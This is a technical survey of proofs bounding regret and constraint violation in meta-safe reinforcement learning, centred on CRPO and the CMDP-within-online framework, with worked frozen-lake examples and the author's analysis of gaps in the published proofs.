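# Theoretical bounds on constraint violation and regret in meta-safe reinforcement learning

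## Background: constrained tasks, learning across tasks, and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep certain costs, such as collisions or energy use, under a limit. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent uses experience on earlier tasks to learn a new one from less data. Meta-safe reinforcement learning combines the last two. Each new task has limits on costs, and experience on earlier tasks should help the agent both stay within them and earn reward. *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proofs about how well this can work. Other groups have since proved different kinds of results, some under the name "constrained meta-reinforcement learning".

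The proofs rest on two older theories, one about decisions under constraints and one about repeated decisions with feedback, known as online learning.

### Constrained tasks

Most of this work models a task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In one test problem from Khattar and colleagues, for example, a robot has to cross a frozen lake, a 4×4 grid of tiles that are either solid ice or holes. The *states* are the 16 tiles and the *actions* are the four directions. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of landing on each tile after each move, since the ice can be slippery and the robot may not land where it aimed. The robot earns a *reward* of 2 for reaching the goal and incurs a *cost* of 1 for falling into a hole, and the *threshold* on cost is 0.3. Each new task is a new lake with holes in different places. A reward or cost that comes m steps in the future counts only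 γᵐ as much as an immediate one, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1.

A *policy* π gives, for every state, a probability for each action. The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward it earns on average,

J₀(π) = E[ Σₘ γᵐ c₀(sₘ, aₘ) ],

where sₘ and aₘ are the state and action at step m and c₀ is the reward function. Putting a cost function cᵢ in place of c₀ gives the expected cost Jᵢ(π). To solve the CMDP is to find the policy that maximises J₀(π) while Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i, where dᵢ is the threshold.

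A limit on expected cost can still allow failures. If we ignore discounting and a fall ends the attempt, the expected cost is the probability of falling, so a threshold of 0.3 lets the robot fall in three attempts out of ten. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to the CMDP model because an agent can meet a limit on average and still enter unsafe states. They instead require the agent to satisfy the constraint at every state it visits, with high probability. Most theorems about meta-safe learning still use the expected-cost constraint, so "safe" in them refers to expected cost.

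An ordinary decision process of this kind always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained one may not, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. In an invented example on the lake, a short route past several holes earns 1.2 on average and costs 0.4, while a long route earns 0.8 and costs 0.1. The short route breaks the limit of 0.3. But a robot that takes the short route two times in three, and the long one otherwise, has an expected cost of (2/3)(0.4) + (1/3)(0.1) = 0.3, which is exactly at the limit. It earns (2/3)(1.2) + (1/3)(0.8) ≈ 1.07 on average, more than the long route alone. A policy like this, which draws one of several policies at the start and then sticks to it, is called a *mixture policy*.

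The long route's cost is 0.2 below the limit. *Slater's condition* is the assumption that some policy has slack of this kind, meaning that Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ − ξ for every cost i, with a safety margin ξ > 0. Many bounds have ξ in the denominator, because a learner with little slack has little room to explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish two margins: the margin of the safe policy the learner already knows and the largest margin of any policy. A robot that knows only the long route has a known margin of 0.2. If the ice is not slippery, a robot that pushes against the bank at its starting corner never falls, so the largest margin is the full limit of 0.3.

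The Slater condition can be made stronger when there are many tasks. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes a *simultaneous* Slater condition, under which one policy has margin ξ on every task in the family. The paper's example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions in every task. In the non-slippery lakes, a policy that always pushes against the bank would satisfy the condition wherever the holes are, although it receives no reward.

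### Describing and comparing policies

An algorithm needs a policy in the form of numbers that it can adjust. In a *softmax policy* each pair of state and action has a number θ(s, a), and the probability of the action is

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ exp θ(s, a′),

with the sum running over all actions a′. The lake needs 16 × 4 = 64 such numbers. If on some tile the number for "right" is 1 and the other three are 0, the robot goes right with probability e/(e + 3) ≈ 0.475 and in each other direction with probability 0.175. No finite θ brings an action's probability down to zero.

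The usual measure of how far apart two policies are in a given state is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

KL(p | q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

Suppose the best policy for a task goes right from a given tile with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. Its divergence from a policy that picks all four directions equally is 0.7 log(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.721 − 0.275 = 0.446, using natural logarithms. The divergence is about 0.022 if the second policy goes right with probability 0.6 and splits the rest evenly, and about 3.2 if it goes left with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01. Starting with a policy that strongly favors the wrong direction is therefore far worse than starting with a uniform one, and if q rules out an action that p uses, the divergence is infinite. The divergence is also asymmetric,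 since exchanging p and q in the first calculation gives 0.430.

A policy has many states, so the proofs need a weighted average of these divergences. The weights come from the *visitation distribution*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

ν(s) = (1 − γ) Σₘ γᵐ P(sₘ = s).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot walks straight to the goal in six moves and stays there. The starting tile then has weight 0.1, the next tile 0.09, and the goal 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. A divergence of 0.446 on the starting tile adds about 0.045 to the average, and a divergence on a tile the robot never reaches adds nothing. Khattar and colleagues run a method called CRPO inside each task. Its single-task guarantee includes the average divergence from the task's optimal policy to the initial policy, weighted by the optimal policy's visits.

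### Learning where to start

Li and colleagues sort meta-reinforcement learning methods into two families. Gradient-based methods, of which MAML is the best known, learn a starting point from which a few gradient updates are enough to do well on a new task. Methods in the other family, such as PEARL and VariBAD, use the agent's experience to infer which task it is probably facing, and adapt the policy to that guess without further gradient updates. Much of the safety theory is about learned starting points. On the lake, a robot with a good starting point would already tend to move towards the goal corner, and would only have to learn where the holes are this time.

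Researchers study this in two settings. In the *sequential* setting, tasks arrive one at a time, t = 1, 2, …, T. Before each task, the meta-learner (the outer algorithm that works across tasks) chooses an initial policy, and the agent then makes M policy updates on the task. There is no separate practice phase, so early tasks count towards the result as much as late ones. Khattar and colleagues use this setting. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) also uses it, with each next task drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current one. It applies a mask to the policy that pushes the probability of unsafe actions close to zero.

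In the *distributional* setting, tasks are drawn from one probability distribution and learning has two phases. Ni and Kamgarpour describe a training phase in simulation, where the agent can sample as many tasks as it likes, query the outcome of any action in any state, and violate the constraints without consequence. In their test phase, the agent faces one new, unknown task in the real world, where it can only run a policy from the start and observe what happens, and violations have consequences. Tasks typically differ in properties such as the friction and joint damping of a robot hand. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the same two phases, training a "meta-policy" on the distribution and using it as the initial policy for each new task.

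Theorems in the sequential setting are therefore usually about an average over T tasks. Theorems in the distributional setting can be about the single test task, but only by assuming that it comes from the same source as the training tasks.

### Online learning and regret

Online learning is the theory behind the sequential results. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, sets it out as a repeated game. In round t the learner picks a decision xₜ, and only afterwards learns the loss function fₜ and suffers the loss fₜ(xₜ). An adversary may choose the losses. Since a hostile adversary can make every decision look bad, the total loss by itself is a poor yardstick, and the theory uses regret instead:

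regret = Σₜ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ fₜ(x).

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single decision in hindsight. It is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If regret is √T, for example, the average excess loss per round is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The learner's average performance therefore approaches that of the best fixed decision, though any particular round may still go badly and the best fixed decision may itself be poor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2016) recall in *Improved Dynamic Regret for Non-degenerate Functions* that well-known algorithms achieve regret of order √T for convex losses and log T for strongly convex ones (losses that curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola).

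*Static* regret compares the learner with one fixed decision, while *dynamic* regret compares it with a sequence of decisions that may change every round. Suppose the right opening move alternates between "right" and "down" across 100 lakes, and each wrong opening adds a loss of 1. Either fixed opening is wrong on 50 lakes, so a robot that always opens to the right has a static regret of 0, but its dynamic regret against the best opening for each lake is 50. For this reason, Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger.

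They are also harder to get, because in the worst case no learner achieves sublinear dynamic regret unless change in the comparison sequence or the losses is limited, as Zhao and colleagues (2021) note in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*. A common measure of change is the *path length*, the sum of the distances between successive comparison decisions. It is large for the alternating lakes and small if the best opening changes once in a hundred.

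"Regret" has two meanings in this field. Across tasks, a round is a whole task, the decision is the initial policy, and the loss reflects how badly that policy suited the task. Within one task, a round is an episode (one attempt from start to finish), and the loss is the reward the agent missed.

### Three meanings of a safety guarantee

A theorem that an algorithm is safe may be about the final policy, the total violation during learning, or every policy the agent runs.

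Guarantees about the final policy are the weakest, because an agent can violate the constraint many times before producing that policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) distinguishes *relaxed feasibility*, where the returned policy may exceed the threshold by a small ε, from *strict feasibility*, where it may not exceed it at all. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) in the strict one, up to logarithmic factors. The strict bound is larger by a factor of (H/ξ)², which is 100 when the margin ξ is a tenth of the episode length. The violation bounds of Khattar and colleagues are also about final policies, averaged over tasks.

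A bound on total violation covers the learning period, but what it guarantees depends on how the violations are added. Suppose the robot alternates between a policy with expected cost 0.5 and one with expected cost 0.1. Against the threshold of 0.3, the differences are +0.2 and −0.2. Over 100 episodes they sum to zero, even though the robot was over the limit in 50 of them. Efroni and colleagues call this *error cancellation*. Adding only the positive differences gives 10. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) show that this is a problem in practice, because the standard primal-dual algorithms tend to swing back and forth across the limit. These algorithms raise a penalty on cost when the constraint fails and lower it when the constraint holds. Müller, Alatur and colleagues add a regularising term that damps the swings, and prove that the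 sum of positive differences then grows sublinearly. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also forbids cancellation between the steps of one episode, while still allowing some violation during exploration.

The strictest guarantee is that, with high probability, no policy the agent runs has an expected cost above the threshold. Ni and Kamgarpour call this *safe exploration*, Xu and Zhu call it "anytime safety", and Zuo and Stradi refer to hard constraints. The agent must start with a policy known to be safe. In the method that Zuo and Stradi build on, the agent mixes that policy with a new one it wants to try. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, the safe policy's expected cost is 0.1, and the data so far show only that the new policy's expected cost is at most 0.5. Running the safe policy with probability (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5 then keeps the overall expected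 cost at or below 0.3. If the safe policy's expected cost were 0.25, the probability would be 0.8, and the agent would learn about the new policy much more slowly. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm therefore first searches safely for a policy with a larger margin below the threshold. Its regret over K episodes is of order √K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ), where ξ₀ is the margin of the known safe policy and ξ is the largest margin any policy has. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

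The stronger guarantees imply the weaker ones. If every policy is within the limit, the positive violations add up to zero. If the violations add up to at most B over K episodes, a mixture that draws evenly from the K policies exceeds the threshold by at most B/K. The converse fails for the alternating robot, whose even mixture meets the threshold with an expected cost of exactly 0.3 even though some of its policies exceed it.

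### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on meta-safe learning comes in four kinds. Regret proofs, such as those of Khattar and colleagues, bound the average loss of reward and the average constraint violation over a sequence of tasks. Per-step safety proofs show that each update on a new task leads from one safe policy to another. Xu and Zhu prove this for the case where the initial policy is safe on the task. Sample-complexity proofs give the number of real-world interactions an agent needs before its policy is close to optimal. In Ni and Kamgarpour's work, this number depends on how many reference tasks it takes to cover the task distribution, rather than on the number of states and actions. The fourth kind is simulation experiments, which use the frozen lake environment and simulated bodies such as the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional running robot.

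## The bound for a single task and its dependence on the starting policy

Khattar and colleagues base their multi-task results on a single-task bound for constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), a method that Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced.

### How CRPO works

Unlike the primal-dual algorithms, CRPO has no penalty on cost. Each update works either on the reward alone or on one cost alone, and the agent repeats three operations M times:

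1. It estimates the *action values* of its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each cost has action values of its own.
2. From these it estimates the policy's expected cost Jᵢ and compares it with dᵢ + η, the threshold plus a small tolerance η.
3. If every cost passes, the agent changes the policy to raise the reward. If any cost fails, it picks one that failed and changes the policy to lower it.

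Updates of the first kind are *reward steps* and the others are *cost steps*. At the end, the agent picks one reward step at random and returns the policy it had at that step.

The update is a *natural gradient* step, which measures the size of a change by its effect on the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, a reward step adds αQ(s, a)/(1 − γ) to each θ(s, a), where α is the learning rate. This multiplies each action's probability by exp(αQ(s, a)/(1 − γ)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.05, and the robot on the frozen lake is equally likely to pick any of the four directions on some tile. If the action value is 1 for "right" and 0.2 for the others, a reward step raises the probability of "right" from 0.25 to 0.33. A cost step subtracts instead of adding, so if going right has an expected cost of 0.6 and the other directions 0.1, it lowers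 the probability of "right" from 0.25 to 0.21.

The initial policy may violate the constraints. Xu and colleagues report that CRPO needs little tuning. In simulations of balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum, CRPO brought the costs below their limits sooner than a primal-dual method did. The best step size for the primal-dual method's penalty was 0.005 on one task and 0.0005 on the other, whereas CRPO's learning curves on the pendulum hardly changed as η went from 0.5 to 10.

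### The bound

Let π* be the task's optimal policy and π₀ the initial policy. Write KL₀ for the average divergence KL(π* | π₀) over states, weighted by how often π* visits them. Khattar and colleagues assume that rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the critic (the part of the algorithm that estimates action values) makes no errors. The returned policy's expected shortfall in reward is then at most

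2 KL₀/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The same expression bounds the amount by which its expected cost exceeds each threshold.

The left-hand term grows with the distance between the starting policy and the optimal policy, and it shrinks as the agent makes more or larger updates. The right-hand term grows with the size of the updates, because large updates can overshoot. The result also requires η to be at least as large as the whole expression. If η is too small, every step may be a cost step, which leaves the agent with no policy to return.

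### Why the bound holds

The proof measures progress by the divergence from π* to the current policy. Write KLₘ for this divergence at step m, averaged over states in the same way as KL₀. On a reward step, let the *shortfall* be the reward that the current policy loses against π*. On a cost step, let it be the current policy's cost minus that of π*, for the cost being lowered. Xu and colleagues show that in both cases

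shortfall at step m ≤ (KLₘ − KLₘ₊₁)/α + 2α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

A large shortfall therefore forces the next policy closer to π*. When we add up all M steps, each intermediate divergence appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. The last cannot be negative. Dividing by M gives

average shortfall ≤ KL₀/(αM) + 2α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

Let η be at least as large as the right-hand side, so that the average shortfall over all M steps is at most η. On a cost step, the current policy's cost is more than dᵢ + η and that of π* is at most dᵢ, so the shortfall is more than η. There must therefore be some reward steps, and their average shortfall must be at most η, since otherwise the overall average would be above η. For example, if η = 0.1 and 60 of 100 steps are cost steps, the total shortfall is at most 10. The cost steps account for more than 6, which leaves less than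 4 for the 40 reward steps, an average of less than 0.1.

The agent returns the policy from a randomly chosen reward step, so the policy's expected loss of reward is at most η. The policy's costs exceed their thresholds by at most η because it passed the test.

Khattar and colleagues use this argument in their short proof, but they set η to twice the necessary value. With an exact critic, both terms of the bound can therefore be halved, although the paper does not include this tighter bound.

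### What a better start is worth

A small α makes the left-hand term of the bound large, and a large α does the same to the right-hand term. The best choice makes them equal:

α = √( KL₀(1 − γ)³ / (2|S||A|M) ), which gives a bound of √( 32|S||A| KL₀ / ((1 − γ)³M) ).

The bound is thus proportional to √(KL₀/M), so taking four times as many steps halves it, regardless of the initial policy. A better initial policy reduces the constant but does not change the 1/√M rate, unless that policy is already optimal and KL₀ is zero.

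The lake has 64 state-action pairs, with γ = 0.9 and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose KL₀ is 0.446, the divergence calculated earlier for a uniform policy on one tile. If the initial policy instead has a divergence of 0.022, like the one that already favored the right direction, the bound is about 4.5 times smaller for the same M, or the agent needs about 20 times fewer steps for the same guarantee.

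The agent gets this benefit only if it also lowers its learning rate, because large updates can move it away from a good starting policy. Xu and colleagues use α = √((1 − γ)³/(|S||A|M)), which does not depend on KL₀. With an exact critic, the bound is then (2 KL₀ + 4)·√(|S||A|/((1 − γ)³M)), and the same improvement in the starting policy reduces it by only 17%. The best α depends on KL₀, and therefore on an optimal policy that the agent does not yet know. This is one reason to have the meta-learner set the learning rate as well.

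With KL₀ = 0.446, the bound for the lake falls to 0.1 only after about 91 million steps. With fewer than about 9,100 steps, the bound is above 10, the most any policy could earn, so it is uninformative.

Much of this comes from a loose estimate in the proof, as a calculation found in neither paper shows. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, makes the shortfall on a reward step exactly equal to (KLₘ − KLₘ₊₁)/α plus the average over states, weighted by the visits of π*, of

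(1/α)·( log Σ π(a | s) exp(X(a)) − Σ π(a | s) X(a) ), with X(a) = αQ(s, a)/(1 − γ),

where π is the current policy. Since Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), X lies between 0 and α/(1 − γ)². Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, then limits the bracket to α²/(8(1 − γ)⁴). Cost steps work the same way with the sign of X reversed. The overshoot term in the proof becomes α/(8(1 − γ)⁴), which does not grow with the number of states or actions. On the lake it is 1,250α instead of 128,000α. Together with the halved constants, this brings the 91 million steps down to about 223,000.

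The calculation also accounts for an error in the original proof, which omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the length of the update. The published overshoot term is still large enough whenever 16|S||A| is at least 1/(1 − γ), as it is on the lake, where the two values are 1,024 and 10.

### Why the initial policy must allow every action

If π₀ gives probability zero to an action that π* uses in a state that π* visits, KL₀ is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The algorithm would also fail. Each update multiplies the existing probabilities, so the missing action would stay at probability zero and the agent would never try it.

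Nobody knows in advance which actions π* will take, so Khattar and colleagues require the initial policy to give every action at least a fixed probability ϱ > 0 in every state. They describe this as the minimum requirement for any CRPO guarantee. KL₀ is then at most log(1/ϱ), which is about 4.6 when ϱ = 0.01.

Because of the floor, even the best permitted initial policy can differ slightly from π*. If π* always goes right from some tile, the initial policy can give "right" a probability of at most 0.97 when ϱ = 0.01 and there are four actions, so the divergence there is at least −log 0.97 ≈ 0.03.

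### A gap in the original proof

Xu and colleagues allow for the errors a critic makes in practice. In their proof, either at least half of the M steps are reward steps, or the policies at the reward steps earn on average at least as much as π*.

A policy can earn more than the optimal policy π*, because π* is only the best policy that meets the constraints. CRPO's test also accepts policies that exceed a threshold by up to η. In the earlier lake example, the short route's expected cost was 0.1 over the limit, so it passes the test with η = 0.1, and it earns about 0.13 more than π*.

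This does not invalidate the bound on reward, but it causes a problem in the proof of the bound on violation. That proof adds up the critic's errors over all M steps and divides by the number of reward steps, which it assumes is at least M/2. There may be fewer than M/2 when the policies earn more reward than π*. If only a tenth of the steps were reward steps, the quotient could be five times larger than the proof allows.

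Khattar and colleagues point out the invalid step and repair it by adding Assumption 4. The total reward that the policies at the reward steps earn beyond that of π*, minus any shortfalls, must be less than αηM/2. At least (½ − κ)M steps are then reward steps, for some κ between 0 and ½ that grows with the permitted surplus. The critic's contribution to the violation bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2κ), which becomes very large as κ approaches ½.

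The assumption excludes runs in which the agent earns much of its reward by using the tolerance. The lake example easily violates it, although Khattar and colleagues do not consider it strong. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the assumption permits an average surplus of 0.0025 per step, but a robot that settles on the short route has a surplus of 0.13. Nearly all of this robot's steps could be reward steps, in which case the original proof would work without the assumption.

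A simpler repair, which neither paper uses, seems to make the assumption unnecessary. Xu and colleagues run the critic long enough that, with high probability, its error at each step is at most √((1 − γ)|S||A|/M). The returned policy always comes from a reward step, so only the errors at reward steps affect its violation. If each of these errors is within that limit, so is their average, however few reward steps there are. The violation is then at most η + √((1 − γ)|S||A|/M), which is slightly better than the original theorem's bound. The critic must be accurate for every cost at every step, not only for the quantity being updated, but this adds only a logarithmic factor to its computation. With an exact critic, the bound given earlier needs neither repair.

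The later paper *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) applies a similar method to tasks whose transition probabilities are uncertain. Its proof addresses the same possibility with a separate case for a policy that outperforms the optimal one while violating the relaxed constraint.

### Other methods whose bounds depend on the start

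Khattar and colleagues analyse only one single-task method, CRPO, and list this as a limitation. They expect their approach to apply to other methods once someone writes out how each method's guarantee depends on the initial policy and the step size.

Much of this work is already done for some primal-dual methods. The proof in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) also adds up successive changes in the divergence from the optimal policy. It assumes a uniform initial policy only near the end, where it replaces the starting divergence with its largest possible value, log |A|. Without that replacement, the bound would still depend explicitly on the starting policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) penalises each new policy for its divergence from the previous one, and its proof tracks the divergence from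 a fixed comparison policy to the current one. Both methods also adjust a penalty on cost, so a complete bound would have to include the penalty's starting value.

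## Treating each task as a round of online learning

The single-task bound tightens as the initial policy gets closer to the task's optimal policy. Nobody knows that optimal policy in advance, but a meta-learner that has seen many tasks can learn which initial policies tend to be close. Khattar and colleagues formalize this by using the bound as a loss. In their *CMDP-within-online* framework, each task is one round of an outer online-learning problem, and CRPO runs within each round.

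### The bound as a loss function

Let fₜ(φ) be the KL₀ of task t, the visit-weighted divergence from its optimal policy, written as a function of the initial policy φ. After M updates with learning rate α, the agent's loss of reward and its excess cost are then each at most

Uₜ(φ, α) = 2fₜ(φ)/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

Before task t, the meta-learner picks an initial policy φₜ. The agent runs CRPO from φₜ and returns a policy. The meta-learner then observes the function fₜ, incurs the loss fₜ(φₜ), and picks φₜ₊₁. Khattar and colleagues first analyse an ideal case in which the meta-learner sees the exact optimal policy and its visitation distribution after each task. Their practical algorithm estimates both.

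Using the bound as the loss provides the convexity that most online-learning theory requires. Expected reward and expected cost are not convex functions of the policy, but the divergence fₜ is convex in the action probabilities of φ. It also enters the bounds on reward and on every cost in the same way, so the meta-learner has only one loss to reduce and need not trade reward against safety.

The meta-learner improves a guarantee, but performance may not improve with it. When runs are too short for the bound to be informative, a smaller fₜ does not imply that the robot falls less often.

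### The method's origin in convex problems

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, call this strategy *average regret-upper-bound analysis*, or ARUBA. Each of their tasks is itself an online-learning problem with convex losses, in which the learner makes m decisions. Suppose it uses gradient descent from a starting point φ with learning rate η. If the losses have slope at most G, and θ*ₜ is the best fixed decision for task t, then a textbook theorem bounds the learner's regret on that task by

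‖θ*ₜ − φ‖²/(2η) + ηG²m.

CRPO's bound has the same form, with a distance from the starting point divided by the learning rate, plus a term that grows with the learning rate. When we average over tasks, the best fixed starting point is the mean of the tasks' best decisions θ*ₜ. With the best learning rate, the average bound is proportional to GV√m, where V is the typical distance of the θ*ₜ from their mean. A learner that treats every task separately has a bound proportional to GW√m, where W is the radius of the whole set of possible decisions. If the θ*ₜ lie close enough together that V is a tenth of W, the average bound is about ten times smaller than the bound for separate learning.

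The general argument has two steps. The average regret is at most the average of the bounds, and the average of the bounds is at most

(the outer learner's regret)/T + the average bound for the best fixed start.

If the outer learner has sublinear regret, the first part vanishes as the number of tasks grows, leaving the second part, which is small when the tasks are similar.

An earlier paper by the same authors, *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019), split the loss in the same way. It measured task similarity by the largest distance between any two tasks' best decisions, so a single unusual task could make the bound loose. ARUBA replaces this with an average distance, and Khattar and colleagues do the same.

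The earlier paper also proves that if the best decisions lie in a ball of diameter D*, an adversary can force any method to have an average regret of at least GD*√m/4. Adding more tasks therefore cannot reduce the average regret to zero without stronger assumptions. This bound is for convex losses and does not cover constrained decision processes.

Under the same assumptions, even the crude method of starting each task from the best decision for the previous one comes within a constant factor of the best. The constant still matters when data are scarce. On 812 text-classification tasks built from Wikipedia sentences, starting from the average of past solutions did much better than starting from the last one when each task had few examples.

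ARUBA also allows other measures of distance, including the KL divergence. With the KL divergence, the learner's decisions are probability distributions, and learning the starting point amounts to learning a prior, as the earlier paper notes. Khattar and colleagues need this version because their learner chooses a distribution over actions for every state.

### Average performance and task similarity

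Khattar and colleagues judge the whole procedure by two averages. Let π*ₜ be the optimal policy for task t and π̂ₜ the policy the agent returns. The *task-averaged optimality gap* (TAOG) is

(1/T) Σₜ [ J₀(π*ₜ) − E J₀(π̂ₜ) ],

and the *task-averaged constraint violation* (TACV) for cost i is

(1/T) Σₜ [ E Jᵢ(π̂ₜ) − dᵢ ],

where each task has its own reward, costs and thresholds. The expectation E covers the randomness in the algorithm and the environment. If the robot's returned policies have expected costs of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.28 on three lakes with a threshold of 0.3, the TACV is (0.05 + 0 − 0.02)/3 = 0.01. Errors can thus cancel between tasks, as they can between episodes.

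The TAOG compares the agent with the best policy for each task, so it is a form of dynamic regret, which no learner can keep sublinear in the worst case. The framework avoids this problem by requiring the meta-learner to compete only with the best fixed *initial* policy, which is a static comparison. CRPO then closes the remaining gap to each task's optimum.

That remaining distance defines the *task similarity*,

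D² = min over φ of (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(φ).

Despite its name, D² is small when tasks are similar and zero when one policy is optimal for all of them. If a task has several optimal policies, Khattar and colleagues use the one that makes D² largest.

The best fixed initial policy is, in each state, the average of the tasks' optimal policies, weighted by how often each one visits that state. This follows from a result by Khodak and colleagues, who prove that a weighted mean minimises the weighted sum of divergences for a family of divergences that includes KL. For example, if one task's optimal policy always goes right from a certain tile and has visitation weight 0.1 there, and another's always goes down and has weight 0.02, the best initial policy goes right with probability 0.1/0.12 ≈ 0.83.

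### Deriving the bound for the ideal case

Lemma 1, the first multi-task result of Khattar and colleagues, assumes that the meta-learner is given π*ₜ and its visits after each task, and D² from the start. The agent uses the same learning rate α on every task.

Averaging the single-task bounds gives

TAOG ≤ (2/(αM)) · (1/T) Σₜ fₜ(φₜ) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

Let φ* be the best fixed initial policy. Subtracting fₜ(φ*) from each loss and adding it back gives

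(1/T) Σₜ fₜ(φₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ [ fₜ(φₜ) − fₜ(φ*) ] + D².

The sum on the right is the meta-learner's static regret. Khattar and colleagues assume each fₜ is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ and slope at most L. Standard methods such as online gradient descent then have regret at most L²(log T + 1)/μ.

The logarithm arises because each new task shifts the minimum of the total loss less than the one before. After t tasks, the total loss has curvature of at least μt, so one more task moves its minimum by about L/(μt). A move of that length changes a single task's loss by at most about L²/(μt). Over T tasks, these changes add up to at most about (L²/μ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), and the sum in parentheses is at most log T + 1.

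Write B = D² + L²(log T + 1)/(μT). The bound becomes

TAOG ≤ 2B/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³.

This is the single-task bound with B in place of KL₀, and the same choice of α balances the two terms:

α = √( B(1 − γ)³ / (2|S||A|M) ), which gives TAOG ≤ √( 32|S||A|B / ((1 − γ)³M) ).

The bound on both the TAOG and the TACV is thus of order (1/√M)·√(log T/T + D²) (Lemma 1). Taking more steps on each task reduces the whole bound, while adding tasks reduces only the log T/T term.

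The published proof has 8 where this derivation has 32, so its bound is half as large. The proof seems to include only one of the two equal terms. The smaller constant is still correct, because the single-task bound with an exact critic is twice as large as necessary.

The definition of D² allows any initial policy, but the meta-learner must give every action a probability of at least ϱ, so a small correction is needed. Mixing a little of the uniform policy into φ* meets this requirement and raises the average divergence by at most −log(1 − |A|ϱ), which is about 0.04 for four actions and ϱ = 0.01.

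The bound on the TACV has a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss. CRPO lets the returned policy exceed a threshold by the tolerance η, and its guarantee requires η to be at least as large as the task's own bound Uₜ(φₜ, α). The proof sets η equal to that bound on each task, but the bound contains fₜ(φₜ), which is available to the meta-learner only after the task.

Suppose the agent instead uses one tolerance large enough for any task it might meet. The bound on reward still holds. Every cost step now has a shortfall above the overall average, so the reward steps must average below it. But the guarantee on cost weakens to the bound for the worst possible task, even if the average divergence is small. Lemma 1 as stated therefore supports the claim about reward better than the claim about safety.

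### What similar tasks are worth

A small invented example gives a feel for D². There is one state with two actions, "right" and "down", and each task's optimal policy always takes one of them. Right is best on a share p of the tasks. An initial policy that goes right with probability q has an average divergence of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This is smallest when q = p, so the best starting point is the frequencies themselves. D² is then the *entropy* of the best action, a standard measure of how hard it is to predict. The last column below gives the multi-task bound as a fraction of its value for an even split, after enough tasks that the log T/T term is negligible.

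| Tasks on which right / down is best | D² | Bound relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 100% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 68% |
| 99% / 1% | 0.056 | 28% |

Because of the square root in the bound, even very similar tasks lower it only moderately. Compared with tasks that have nothing in common, the bound is 32% lower for tasks that agree 90% of the time and 72% lower for tasks that agree 99% of the time. The reduction in steps is larger, since the number of steps needed for a given guarantee is proportional to D². The agent needs about half as many steps at 90% agreement and about a twelfth as many at 99%.

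Improving the guarantee on common tasks weakens it on rare ones. At 99% agreement, the best start chooses down with probability 0.01. On a task where down is best, the divergence is therefore −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6, compared with 0.693 for a start that chooses both actions with equal probability. The learning rate is also wrong for this task because the meta-learner has tuned it to the average. Together, these effects make the guarantee on the rare task about 12 times weaker than that of a uniform start with its own best learning rate.

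Copying the previous task's optimal policy works badly here, although in the convex problems it comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Without a floor, the divergence is infinite whenever the best action changes. With a floor of 0.01 and an even split in random order, the average divergence is about 2.3, more than three times that of the uniform start.

D² is at most log|A|, however different the tasks are. The divergence from any policy to the uniform policy is log|A| minus the policy's entropy, so it never exceeds log|A|, and the best fixed starting policy does at least as well as the uniform one.

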